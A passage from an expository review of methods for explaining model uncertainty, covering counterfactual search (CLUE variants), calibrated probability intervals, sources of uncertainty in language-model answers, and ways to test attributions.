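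A weak autoencoder can make a set of counterfactuals look more varied than it should. In the same paper, searches with shorter codes reached more classes within a given radius because the decoder could not reproduce the original digit and produced blurry, generic shapes instead. Comparing the original's uncertainty with that of its reconstruction, as in the previous section, is therefore just as necessary for a set.

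Ley and colleagues also suggest summarising the set as a distribution over classes. The later paper weights each class by the inverse square of its lowest cost, where cost combines uncertainty and distance. If the lowest cost is 1 for a 7 and 2 for a 9, the 7 gets 80 per cent and the 9 gets 20 per cent. The result is a readable summary of which confident classes are close to the image, but the 80 per cent is not the probability that the writer meant a 7. It depends on the exponent chosen, and an inverse cube would fit the same idea but give 89 and 11 per cent.

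### Rewarding differences between counterfactuals

Random starting points produce many near-duplicates. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* therefore introduces ∇-CLUE, which searches for k counterfactuals together and adds a reward for their diversity, D:

L(z₁, …, z_k) = (1/k) Σ L(zᵢ) − λ_D D(z₁, …, z_k)

All k codes must stay within the ball, and setting λ_D to zero gives δ-CLUE again. The paper considers six measures of diversity:

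| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Determinant | The determinant of a matrix whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + the distance between them) |
| Average pairwise distance | The mean distance over all pairs |
| Coverage | For each feature, the largest increase plus the largest decrease from the original, averaged over features |
| Prediction coverage | For each class, the highest probability it receives from any counterfactual in the set, averaged over classes |
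| Distinct labels | The fraction of all classes that appear in the set |
| Label entropy | The entropy of the predicted classes in the set, divided by its maximum |

The first two measures can fall when a new counterfactual gives the user another useful option. For (1, 1) and (2, 2), which differ by a total of 2, the determinant is 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89. Adding (1.5, 1.5) lowers the determinant to 0.56 and the average distance from 2 to 1.33, while coverage stays at 1. The paper found similar declines on MNIST, so the determinant and average distance are comparable only between sets of the same size. Coverage also has a weakness, because one completely black image and one completely white image would reach the maximum. The three class-based measures are of little use when there are only two classes.

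In the main experiment, the researchers generated ten counterfactuals for each of the eight most uncertain inputs in MNIST and in the credit card data, and used the determinant as the reward. Raising the determinant's weight also improved almost every other measure, and ∇-CLUE needed fewer counterfactuals than δ-CLUE to reach the same diversity, but the average uncertainty rose. The researchers call this increase small in the main text. In an appendix, they write that performance "degrades" but that the extra diversity can be worth it.

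The form of the reward affects the results. The researchers also tried finding counterfactuals one at a time, with a simple penalty for closeness to earlier ones. With 100 counterfactuals per digit, stronger penalties reduced diversity, and δ-CLUE did better on every measure they reported. They did not test how much ∇-CLUE's results depend on the random seed, or whether people find its sets more informative.

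### Learning one change for a whole group

GLAM-CLUE, the paper's other method, replaces the separate searches with one learned change. A practitioner first defines a group of uncertain inputs and a group of certain ones, such as unclear and clear 4s. The method then learns a single shift θ, which it adds to the code of every uncertain input. With ψ as the decoder, training minimises

λ_θ Σⱼ |θⱼ| + the average over uncertain codes z of min ‖ψ(z + θ) − x‖²

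where the minimum is over the certain examples x. The first term keeps the shift small, and the second brings each decoded result close to some certain example. The uncertainty estimate does not appear in this objective and serves only to sort the examples into groups. That explains much of the speed, because repeated uncertainty calculations take up most of CLUE's time. It also means that a user should calculate the uncertainty of each result before relying on it.

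GLAM-CLUE took 0.0238 seconds per counterfactual on MNIST, about 200 times faster than CLUE, and was 186 times faster on the credit card data. Training took 17.6 seconds on average, so the method saves time from the fourth explanation onwards. However, it produced better counterfactuals when trained on CLUE's results instead of real examples the model was certain about, and each of those results takes almost five seconds to generate.

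Two simple alternatives are as fast as GLAM-CLUE, taking 0.024 to 0.031 seconds. One adds the difference between the average certain and average uncertain input, and the other returns the nearest certain training example. Both also reached low uncertainty, but they changed the image much more. On a combined measure of uncertainty and distance, GLAM-CLUE was clearly better than both and comparable to CLUE.

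For uncertain 4s, 98 per cent of GLAM-CLUE's counterfactuals were classified as 4s, compared with 87 per cent of CLUE's. This is partly because the researchers trained GLAM-CLUE's shift to move towards clear 4s but gave CLUE no target class. When the true class is unknown, they suggest trying the shift for each likely class and keeping the best result.

A single shift fails when members of a group need different changes. In the running example, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have a variance of 2/3. Lowering x₁ by 1 removes the variance of the first but moves the second to (0, 2), where the variance is 8/3. No shift helps both, because a shift changes x₁ − x₂ by the same amount for both inputs, and this difference must decrease for the first and increase for the second. Splitting the group in two would solve the problem, and the paper recommends either doing this or using a more flexible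 mapping. However, a neural network that changes each input differently would no longer summarise the group in one explanation.

### Rules that narrow a probability interval

The CLUE methods need a differentiable model and an autoencoder. Calibrated Explanations, a Python package for tabular data, only needs the model's predictions, so it also works with random forests. *Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) extends Calibrated Explanations to find changes that reduce epistemic uncertainty. It states that no earlier method shows which feature changes would make a prediction more certain, but CLUE, which is in its reference list, already did this.

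For classification, the package gives each predicted probability an interval and treats its width as the epistemic uncertainty. It uses a technique called Venn-Abers calibration:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and keep another part for calibration.
2. Add the new case to the calibration set with the label 0. Fit a curve that never decreases from the classifier's scores to the labels, and read off the new case's probability, which is the lower bound.
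3. Repeat this with the label 1 to get the upper bound.

Suppose the curve groups a loan applicant with nine calibration cases with similar scores, six of which repaid. The lower bound is 6/10 and the upper bound 7/10. With 99 similar cases and 66 repayments, the bounds would be 0.66 and 0.67. The package combines the bounds into one probability, high/(1 − low + high), which is 0.64 for the first applicant.

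This width is a limited measure of epistemic uncertainty because it depends on the input only through the classifier's score. Two applicants with the same score get the same interval, even if one is unlike anyone in the training data. An applicant's chance of repaying can also be well outside the interval, because calibration describes the average over many cases. Löfström and colleagues' claim that the true probability must be one of the two bounds is therefore too strong.

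To find alternatives, the package changes one feature at a time and recalculates the probability and its interval. It produces a list of rules such as "if chlorides were below 0.04", and can also combine rules for several features. Löfström and colleagues call an alternative "ensured" if its interval is narrower than the original one.

They also sort the alternatives by what happens to the prediction. An alternative is "potential" if its interval includes 0.5, because the predicted class is then in doubt. The table assumes that the predicted class originally has a probability of 0.6:

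| Type | Meaning | Example interval | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The class changes | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Counter-potential | The class probably changes | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Semi-potential | The class probably stays, with less support | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Semi-factual | The class stays, with less support | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Super-potential | Support rises, but the class is still in doubt | 0.45 to 0.90 | 0.62 |
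| Super-factual | The class stays, with more support | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.82 |

#### The ensured ranking

Because the lists can be long, Löfström and colleagues rank the alternatives with a score that combines the interval width U and the probability P of the originally predicted class:

score = (1 − |w|)(1 − U) + |w| P

The user chooses a weight w between −1 and 1, and a negative w puts a minus sign before P. Only the width counts when w = 0, and only the probability counts when w is 1 or −1. The recommended value is 0.5.

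The ensured ranking can place alternatives that increase the uncertainty above ones that reduce it. Suppose the original interval is 0.10 wide. An alternative with P = 0.70 and U = 0.05 scores 0.825 at the recommended weight, while one with P = 0.85 and U = 0.15 scores 0.85. The second ranks higher although it widens the interval. In one of the paper's examples, from the California house price data, the top-ranked alternatives greatly raised the probability but slightly increased the uncertainty. A user who wants lower uncertainty can avoid this by removing the alternatives that widen the interval before ranking the rest. The score also doesn't account for how much the features have to change.

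#### What the experiments measured

Löfström and colleagues counted the alternatives for random forests trained on wine and Californian house price data. For house prices, the prediction was whether the price fell below a threshold. The table gives averages per case:

| Data and rules | Calibration cases | Alternatives | Potential | Ensured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, single features | 100 | 13.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
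| Wine, single features | 500 | 15.2 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| Wine, with combinations | 100 | 33.8 | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| Wine, with combinations | 500 | 39.0 | 1.2 | 17.3 |
| House prices, single features | 100 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| House prices, single features | 500 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 16.7 |
| House prices, with combinations | 100 | 71.2 | 9.8 | 33.9 |
| House prices, with combinations | 500 | 73.8 | 2.2 | 36.4 |

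Between 31 and 59 per cent of the alternatives narrowed the interval, so the filter alone leaves a user with up to 36 options. With more calibration data, the class was uncertain for far fewer alternatives, as one would expect. These counts show why users need filters, but not that the selected alternatives are correct or useful. The experiments did not compare the method with another or test it with users.

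One of the paper's examples is also less informative than it seems. For one wine, four of the ten top-ranked alternatives lowered chlorides from 0.06 to below 0.04, and Löfström and colleagues conclude that chlorides are crucial for reducing the uncertainty. But they had set w to 1, which ranks alternatives by probability alone, and almost every alternative for this wine reduced the uncertainty.

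#### What the software does not guarantee

The documentation for the Calibrated Explanations package is more cautious than the paper. Its *Ensured Explanations Playbook* describes the method as a way to filter and rank existing rules, and says that the intervals are reliable only if the calibration data match the cases the model will be used on. Its *Calibrated interval semantics* says there is no guarantee once the data change over time. The intervals attached to rules describe how the model responds to altered inputs. They are not guaranteed ranges for each feature or forecasts of what would happen if someone made the change.

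The *Playbook* suggests maximum interval widths of 0.05 to 0.10 for medical diagnosis and 0.10 to 0.15 for financial decisions, but gives no evidence for these numbers. An absolute limit is still a useful addition to the ensured filter, because the filter would accept an interval that narrows only from 0.40 to 0.39.

Changing one feature at a time can create unrealistic cases, so the Calibrated Explanations package has an optional "guarded" mode that removes alternatives that look too unlike the calibration data. The package's *Guarded explanations* warns that this mode checks only one or two representative values in each range, so other values under the same rule might fail. The mode also doesn't test the original input. With only one feature, replacing an extreme value with a typical one always produces a plausible case. The package has a separate function for checking the original input,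 and users should run it first.

### Low uncertainty as a condition instead of a goal

Schut et al. and Sokol et al. use low uncertainty only to keep counterfactual explanations of a prediction realistic, not to explain the uncertainty itself.

The running example shows how the two aims differ. Suppose a lender approves applications with an average prediction of at least 8. The average is 6 at (2, 1), and both (3, 1) and (2, 2) raise it to 8 with a total change of 1. The variance is 8/3 at (3, 1) and zero at (2, 2), so a method that avoids uncertainty would recommend (2, 2). It would reject (1, 1) because the average there is only 4, even though (1, 1) is a good explanation of the uncertainty at (2, 1).

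Counterfactuals of uncertainty and of the prediction also differ when the prediction is confident. For an applicant with the features (1, 1), the three models agree, so there is no uncertainty to explain and CLUE's objective gives no reason to change the input. A counterfactual of the prediction still exists, and the applicant may well want it.

### Choosing which counterfactuals to show

Sokol and colleagues list ten desirable properties of counterfactuals for predictions, and several are also useful for uncertainty. Plausibility requires an input that could occur in real life. Connectedness, a stricter version, requires a nearby training example in the same predicted class that can be reached without crossing into another class. In the running example, (1, 1) and (2, 2) are training examples, while (1.5, 1.5) only lies between them. The curved ensemble, which fits the training data equally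 well, supports choosing the training examples, because its variance is zero at both of them but 0.0006 at (1.5, 1.5), the same as at the original input. Recalculating the uncertainty with a second reasonable model is a good way to remove counterfactuals that work only for the first.

Sparse counterfactuals change few features, which makes them easier to read. Sparsity also favours (1, 1) and (2, 2) here, but it can conflict with plausibility when features normally change together. For example, reducing an applicant's age without reducing their length of employment is sparse but may be impossible. In that case, it is better to show both changes.

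Whether a feature can change matters most when the explanation is meant as advice. Sokol and colleagues would exclude counterfactuals that change a person's ethnicity or lower their age, since nobody can make those changes. But if the model becomes certain when a 19-year-old applicant's age is changed to 30, the training data may have too few young applicants, and a filter for changeable features would hide this from a developer. Even when the applicant could make the change, the counterfactual describes a different record and does not resolve the uncertainty about the present one.

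The user should also know which kind of uncertainty fell. The experiments with δ-CLUE, ∇-CLUE and GLAM-CLUE used total entropy, which can fall while the epistemic part rises. Suppose both members of a two-model ensemble give a class a probability of 0.5 at the original input, and give it 0.95 and 0.55 at the counterfactual. The total falls from 1 bit to 0.81, while the epistemic part rises from 0 to 0.17 because the members now disagree. Ensured explanations can instead leave the other part high. An alternative with a probability interval of 0.49 to 0.51 has little epistemic uncertainty by their measure, but the class is still about as likely as not. Reporting the total and both parts before and after the change would reveal either problem.

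When the closest counterfactuals belong to different classes, showing only the one that requires the smallest change hides the ambiguity that made the model uncertain. For a digit that could be a 7 or a 9, showing the closest plausible example of each is more informative, even if one requires a larger change.

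## Explaining why a language model is uncertain

A question to a language model can be ambiguous, like a digit halfway between a 7 and a 9. The answer to "Who is the president of this country?" depends on the country, so the user needs to say which one. A model can also be uncertain because it lacks the facts, or its answers may vary only because the software picks words at random. The earlier methods explain a number or a short list of class probabilities, but explaining uncertainty in generated text first requires deciding when two answers disagree.

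### Measuring disagreement in meaning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding rule picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling picks at random according to the probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Entropy computed from these answer probabilities would be misleading, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" would count as different answers.

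A language model can word the same answer in different ways, so the usual way to estimate its uncertainty is to sample several answers and group them by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a measure of this kind, semantic entropy, in 2023. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other and, if they do, puts them in the same group. The entropy of the groups is the uncertainty estimate. Suppose ten samples contain "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. The entropy is 1.57 bits if the answers are grouped by wording and 0.88 bits if they are grouped by meaning. The original measure also weights the answers by their probabilities.

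Semantic entropy doesn't show where the disagreement started. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources: the input, the model's parameters, the next-token probabilities and the decoding. Uncertainty in the first two carries over into the others, so an ambiguous question and a missing fact can both produce answers that disagree. Decoding can also add errors by itself. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 model who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons. Greedy decoding always gave the right answer, John Astin, but sampling sometimes gave Ted Cassidy.

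### How a single score fails

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how uncertainty scores respond to different sources of uncertainty. They created three versions of each of 539 questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked and edited. The first version has one correct answer. The second accepts any of several answers, such as either main faction in the English Civil War. The third leaves out a necessary detail, such as the name of a region, so the only correct response is to ask for it or decline to answer.

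They tried 16 uncertainty methods on five models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. To score a method, they discarded up to 75 per cent of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the method ordered the answers ideally, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The table shows the scores of four of the methods, averaged over the five models.

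| Method | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' total probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the chosen one. Sequence entropy averages the negative log-probabilities of the sampled answers. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct.

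All 16 methods did worse, on average, when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Questions with several correct answers made the estimates too high. If a model can name five desert animals and gives each equally often, the entropy is 2.3 bits even though every answer is right. Ambiguous questions made the estimates too low. The models often answered the same reading of the question each time, so their samples agreed and the estimated uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

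The models responded with a clarifying question in at most 3.5 per cent of ambiguous cases, and three of the five never did. But Goloburda and colleagues had instructed them to provide only the answer, in one sentence, which discourages questions. The low rate therefore shows little about how the models would behave in ordinary conversation. The failure of the scores still matters, because many applications also require short answers.

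### Clarifying the question

One way to detect ambiguity in a question is to clarify it and see whether the answers change. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write several clarifications of a question, such as "This country refers to the US". They add each one to the question and compare the sampled answers. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, since each clarified question is a nearby input on which the model may be more certain. Users can usually supply a clarification, unlike a change in age or blood pressure.

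If q_c is the distribution of answers under clarification c, and q̄ is the average of these distributions, the part of the uncertainty due to ambiguity is

ambiguity = H(q̄) − average of H(q_c)

The same formula splits an ensemble's entropy, but there the disagreement between members is the epistemic part. Here one model answers several versions of a question, and the disagreement between its answers is the aleatoric part because it comes from the question.

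Suppose a user asks who is president of "this country", and the clarifying model suggests France and Brazil as equally likely readings. The answering model gives the following answers in ten samples each, where A, B and C are three names:

| Question | Answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified as France | A ten times | 0 bits |
| Clarified as Brazil | B five times, C five times | 1 bit |
| Both combined | A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | 1.5 bits |

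The average entropy after clarification is 0.5 bits, so ambiguity accounts for 1 bit of the total of 1.5. The other 0.5 bits come entirely from Brazil, where the model is still uncertain about the name. Naming the country removes the uncertainty if the user meant France, but if they meant Brazil, the model also needs a source to look up the answer.

Comparing the uncertainty before and after clarification can fail. If the model assumes that the original question is about France, it will answer A every time, with an entropy of zero. Specifying Brazil would then appear to raise the uncertainty by 1 bit. The formula still finds 1 bit of ambiguity because it computes the total from the clarified questions. It can therefore detect confident answers to ambiguous questions, for which the scores in Goloburda and colleagues' test were misleading.

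The result depends on the clarifications. If the clarifying model had suggested only France, the estimated ambiguity would have been zero. Hou and colleagues tested the ambiguity estimate on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have marked ambiguous questions. GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. The estimate separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model directly. With the dataset's own clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so better clarifications would improve the estimate considerably.

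On a second dataset, of ambiguous instructions that the researchers generated using ChatGPT, the AUROC was 0.813, or 0.967 with the reference clarifications. They deliberately made these ambiguities explicit, while those in AmbigQA can be hard to notice without reading a Wikipedia page. When they put the clarified questions through a second round of clarification, the ambiguity estimate was much lower than in the first, as it should be.

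Hou and colleagues caution that the uncertainty remaining after clarification measures missing knowledge only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. They acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. The desert-animal question, for example, is already clear, so clarification doesn't reduce its 2.3 bits of uncertainty, even though the model isn't missing any knowledge.

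### Inferring the source from the answers

The sampled answers may already contain clues about why they differ. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. In some answers the model named Robert Borden and added that he served until July, and in others it named Arthur Meighen and added that he took office in July. The model evidently had the facts, and its answers differed because "in 1920" covers part of both men's terms.

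Their method samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question if the entropy of the answers is above a threshold. A second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, then reads the question and the answers and attributes the uncertainty to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. The prompt presents the answers as those of a fictional person called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own. If knowledge is missing, the second model also names the missing fact.

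No dataset contains the true source of a model's uncertainty for each question. Nan and colleagues therefore clarified the questions and checked whether uncertainty fell most for those labelled ambiguous. They used 2,002 questions from AmbigQA and 500 from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The table gives the percentage fall in average uncertainty for each label:

| Data and answering model | Ambiguity | Both | Missing knowledge |
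|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37 | 28 | 24 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42 | 32 | 30 |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67 | 54 | 52 |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 24 | 24 |

The order is right in every row, and it stayed the same when Llama 3 analysed its own answers. But the gaps are often small. With GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA, clarification helped the "ambiguous" questions only 4 percentage points more than the others, and the results for "both" and missing knowledge were almost the same. Clarification also removed 24 to 52 per cent of the uncertainty that the second model had attributed to missing knowledge alone. Some of those labels may be wrong, or the clarifications may have supplied useful facts.

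Selection probably explains part of every fall in entropy as well. Nan and colleagues kept only questions with high entropy in one batch of ten answers, and some of these were high by chance. Their average entropy would be lower in a second batch even with the questions unchanged. Sampling answers to the original questions again would show how much of the fall is due to clarification.

The researchers tested the named gaps on physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, an expert-level test with ten options per question. They searched the web for the missing concept, put a short passage about it before the question and sampled answers again. On the uncertain questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30 to 72 per cent in physics and from 37 to 74 per cent in chemistry. Llama 3 8B gained only 5 to 6 percentage points. In a manual check of 40 questions, 23 answers were still wrong with the passage,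 usually because of faulty logic or calculation.

These gains suggest that the passages helped, at least for GPT-4o. They are weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right, since a passage found by searching for the question's general topic might have helped as much. This may not matter to someone who wants better answers, but a developer choosing new training data needs to know which fact was missing.

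### Varying the wording, the weights and the sampling

Taparia and colleagues change one part of the process at a time and compute the semantic entropy of the resulting answers:

- For input ambiguity, GPT-5-nano writes five paraphrases of the question, and the model answers each with greedy decoding.
- For missing knowledge, five versions of the model answer the original question. They share the same base model but have different small sets of added weights, which the researchers trained from different random seeds.
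- For decoding randomness, one model samples five answers to the original question.

The three estimates don't add up to a total, and Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the sources overlap. They tested how well each estimate identified wrong answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What varied | Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Trivia, Gemma 3 27B | Arithmetic, Llama 3 8B | Arithmetic, Gemma 3 27B |
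|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |
| Added weights | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Sampling | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |

On trivia questions, the wording and sampling estimates both helped predict wrong answers. The model was wrong 17 per cent of the time when both estimates were low and 83 per cent of the time when both were high. The knowledge estimate was no better than chance at predicting errors, although one would expect missing knowledge to matter most on trivia. The five versions of the model probably gave nearly the same answers because they shared almost all their weights, much like the fine-tuned image networks of de Jong and colleagues.

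The name "input ambiguity" is also misleading. A good paraphrase of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous, so a model that always assumes France would give the same answer to every paraphrase and score zero. A clear question could still score high if the model is sensitive to its wording. The estimate measures this sensitivity, which is worth knowing, but asking the user to clarify the question wouldn't reduce it.

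The arithmetic results are hard to interpret. With Gemma 3, two of the three estimates were lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The calibration errors were between 0.81 and 0.93, close to the maximum of 1, which may indicate a problem with the scoring. According to the main text, an answer is correct if it shares enough words with the reference, but according to the appendix, the two must imply each other. These rules could give quite different results for a worked solution that ends in a number.

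### Attributing uncertainty to words

Chen, Du and Ji (2022) described *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* as the first work to explain the uncertainty of pretrained language models. They used two earlier models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify text. Standard attribution methods rank words by how much they support the predicted class. Chen and colleagues looked at the words at the bottom of this ranking, which count against the prediction and so reduce the model's confidence. In one film review that the model classified as positive, removing "dreadful" and "hard" raised its confidence from 69 to 93 per cent.

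Researchers scored words in two ways, by removing one at a time and by estimating Shapley values from 200 samples. On film reviews, toxic comments and political tweets, removing the lowest-scoring words raised the model's confidence, and the increase was generally larger when the words were chosen by Shapley value. In the film reviews, these words often strongly supported the opposite class or were negations such as "not".

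Chen and colleagues then asked people whether removing the marked words would raise the model's confidence. The participants answered correctly in 60 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model, data and method. However, the method selects words whose removal is likely to raise confidence, so someone who always answered yes might also have done well.

The same idea could extend to generated text by removing each word of a question and measuring the change in semantic entropy. With 20 words and ten samples per version, this would take 210 answers. It would also miss a common cause of uncertainty, which is information missing from the question. Deleting words from "Who is the president of this country?" doesn't reveal that the user meant France, but asking the user to clarify would. The "token-level" uncertainty in Ou and colleagues' list is the spread of the model's probabilities for the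 next token, not the effect of removing a word from the question.

### Conflicts between passages

When a model answers from documents, it is often useful to trace its uncertainty to particular passages. A fact-checker who reads "90% sure" or "I'm not sure" still doesn't know which evidence to check, a limitation that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) introduced CLUE, a method that leaves the input unchanged and explains the uncertainty in words, by describing conflicts and agreements in the evidence. It is unrelated to the method of the same name by Antorán and colleagues, which searches for an input that the model is more certain about.

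The model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence, and classifies the claim as supported, refuted or neutral. The entropy of these three labels is the uncertainty estimate. The method then works as follows:

1. Find the attention head in the last layer that matters most for the verdict. An attention head is a part of the network that determines how strongly each token draws on the others.
2. Use its scores to find pairs of phrases with strong links, either between the claim and a piece of evidence or between the two pieces of evidence.
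3. Ask another model, GPT-4o in the main tests, whether each pair agrees, disagrees or is unrelated.
4. Give the three strongest pairs to the original model and ask it to explain how they affect its confidence.

A second version also reduces the model's attention to all other text while it writes the explanation. Steps 1 and 2 select phrases that matter for the verdict, but these may not be the phrases that matter most for the uncertainty. The explanations mentioned at most 44 per cent of the selected pairs, and between 20 and 83 per cent of the pairs they mentioned had not been selected.

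Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from an ordinary prompt and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. Random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first about 67 per cent of the time. The participants put one first 73 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 68 per cent for overall quality. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a consistent preference for CLUE, but the advantage in helpfulness is small and the result for overall quality is no evidence of a preference.

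The method also explains only uncertainty that comes from the evidence. If neither document addresses the claim, or the model lacks background knowledge, the strongest pairs of phrases may have little to do with why the model is uncertain.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also give its own reasons for being unsure. If those reasons were reliable, the other methods would be unnecessary. Some studies have tested the confidence a model states as a number. Hou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's stated confidence identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.704 on factual questions but only 0.581 on arithmetic, where semantic entropy reached 0.882. In Goloburda and colleagues' test with one correct answer per question, stated confidence scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors, so its score is uncertain.

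A language model can report its confidence accurately but give the wrong reason for its uncertainty. For example, it could correctly report 60 per cent confidence and attribute its uncertainty to a conflict between two documents that had no effect on its probabilities. Training on text rewards plausible explanations, which may not identify what caused the uncertainty.

Sun and colleagues directly tested the reasons a model gives for its uncertainty. Their comparison prompt asked the model which conflicting or supporting passages affected its uncertainty, but supplied no pairs of phrases. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, measured how much the entropy of the verdict changed, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. If the explanations reflect what drives the uncertainty, mentions of the word should correlate positively with the change in entropy.

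| Model and dataset | Own account | CLUE | CLUE with attention steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo 2 13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

HealthVer contains health claims, and DRUID contains claims closer to those that fact-checkers handle in practice. In all six cases, the models' own explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones. CLUE's explanations did better, but a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation, so they are still a weak guide to what changed the entropy.

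The test is also narrow, because a random adjective is rarely a reason anyone would give for doubt. An explanation could correctly describe a conflict in the evidence and still not mention the adjective. The models tested were also open models from 2024 with 9 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4.1's better stated confidence suggests that more capable models might also give better reasons, but a test of confidence can't establish that. Until similar tests on current models show otherwise, it is safer to treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis.

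A user can often test the model's stated reason for its uncertainty. If the reason is a missing country name, the user can supply the name and sample the answers again. If the answers still differ, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If they now agree, it is worth adding an irrelevant detail to the original question instead, because some models change their answers whenever the wording changes.

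## Testing whether an explanation is right

A user can test a language model's stated reason by changing the question and sampling new answers. Feature scores are harder to test, because it is often unclear what would make a score wrong. In the running example, the methods give different answers for the same input, (2, 1), where the variance is 2/3:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
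| Sensitivity analysis (size of the slope) | 4/3 | 4/3 | How fast does the variance change if this feature changes slightly? |
| Covariance, diagonal summary | 8/3 | 2/3 | How much do the models disagree about this feature's contribution? |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, zero baseline | 4/3 | −2/3 | How much does the feature add to the variance between (0, 0) and (2, 1)? |
| Shapley values, random training examples | 0 | 2/3 | How much does the feature raise the variance above that of typical inputs? |

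The two features tie in the top row, x₁ leads by 4 to 1 in the second, and x₂ reduces the uncertainty in the third. All three answers are correct, so disagreement between methods is not evidence that one of them has failed. The 4 to 1 ratio is not a reason to change x₁ first, however, because lowering x₁ reduces the variance by as much as raising x₂ does.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is right. Integrated gradients and Shapley values match here because they use the same baseline and the variance is a quadratic function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements between methods to choices such as the baseline, the path from it and the meaning of a missing feature. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A test of an explanation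 has to start from the question the user wants answered.

### Removing the highest-scoring features

The most common test of whether scores reflect what the model computes is feature flipping, which Bley and colleagues used for their benchmark. It replaces features from the highest score down, and a smaller area under the uncertainty curve is better. The result depends on the replacement values. In the running example, they decide which ranking wins:

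| Replacement | Variance after replacing x₁ first | Variance after replacing x₂ first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2/3 | 8/3 | x₁ first |
| Training average, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | x₂ first |
| Value that matches the other feature | 0 | 0 | Tie |

An attribution with a zero baseline ranks x₁ first, and it performs best if the test also replaces missing features with zeros. The test then partly measures whether the two define a missing feature the same way. The test also uses only the order of the attribution scores, so it can't distinguish scores of 8/3 and 2/3 from 4/3 and −2/3.

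As with Shapley values, replacing a feature can create an unusual input. Schiller and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such tests, because removing one source of uncertainty may introduce another. An ensemble may also be falsely certain about the altered input.

The choice of test cases also affects the result. Bley and colleagues used the 100 most uncertain inputs in each dataset. Almost any replacement makes such an input more typical, so its uncertainty will tend to fall whichever feature is replaced first. Repeating the test with features in random order shows how much of the fall is due to the explanation's ranking.

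### Planting a source of uncertainty

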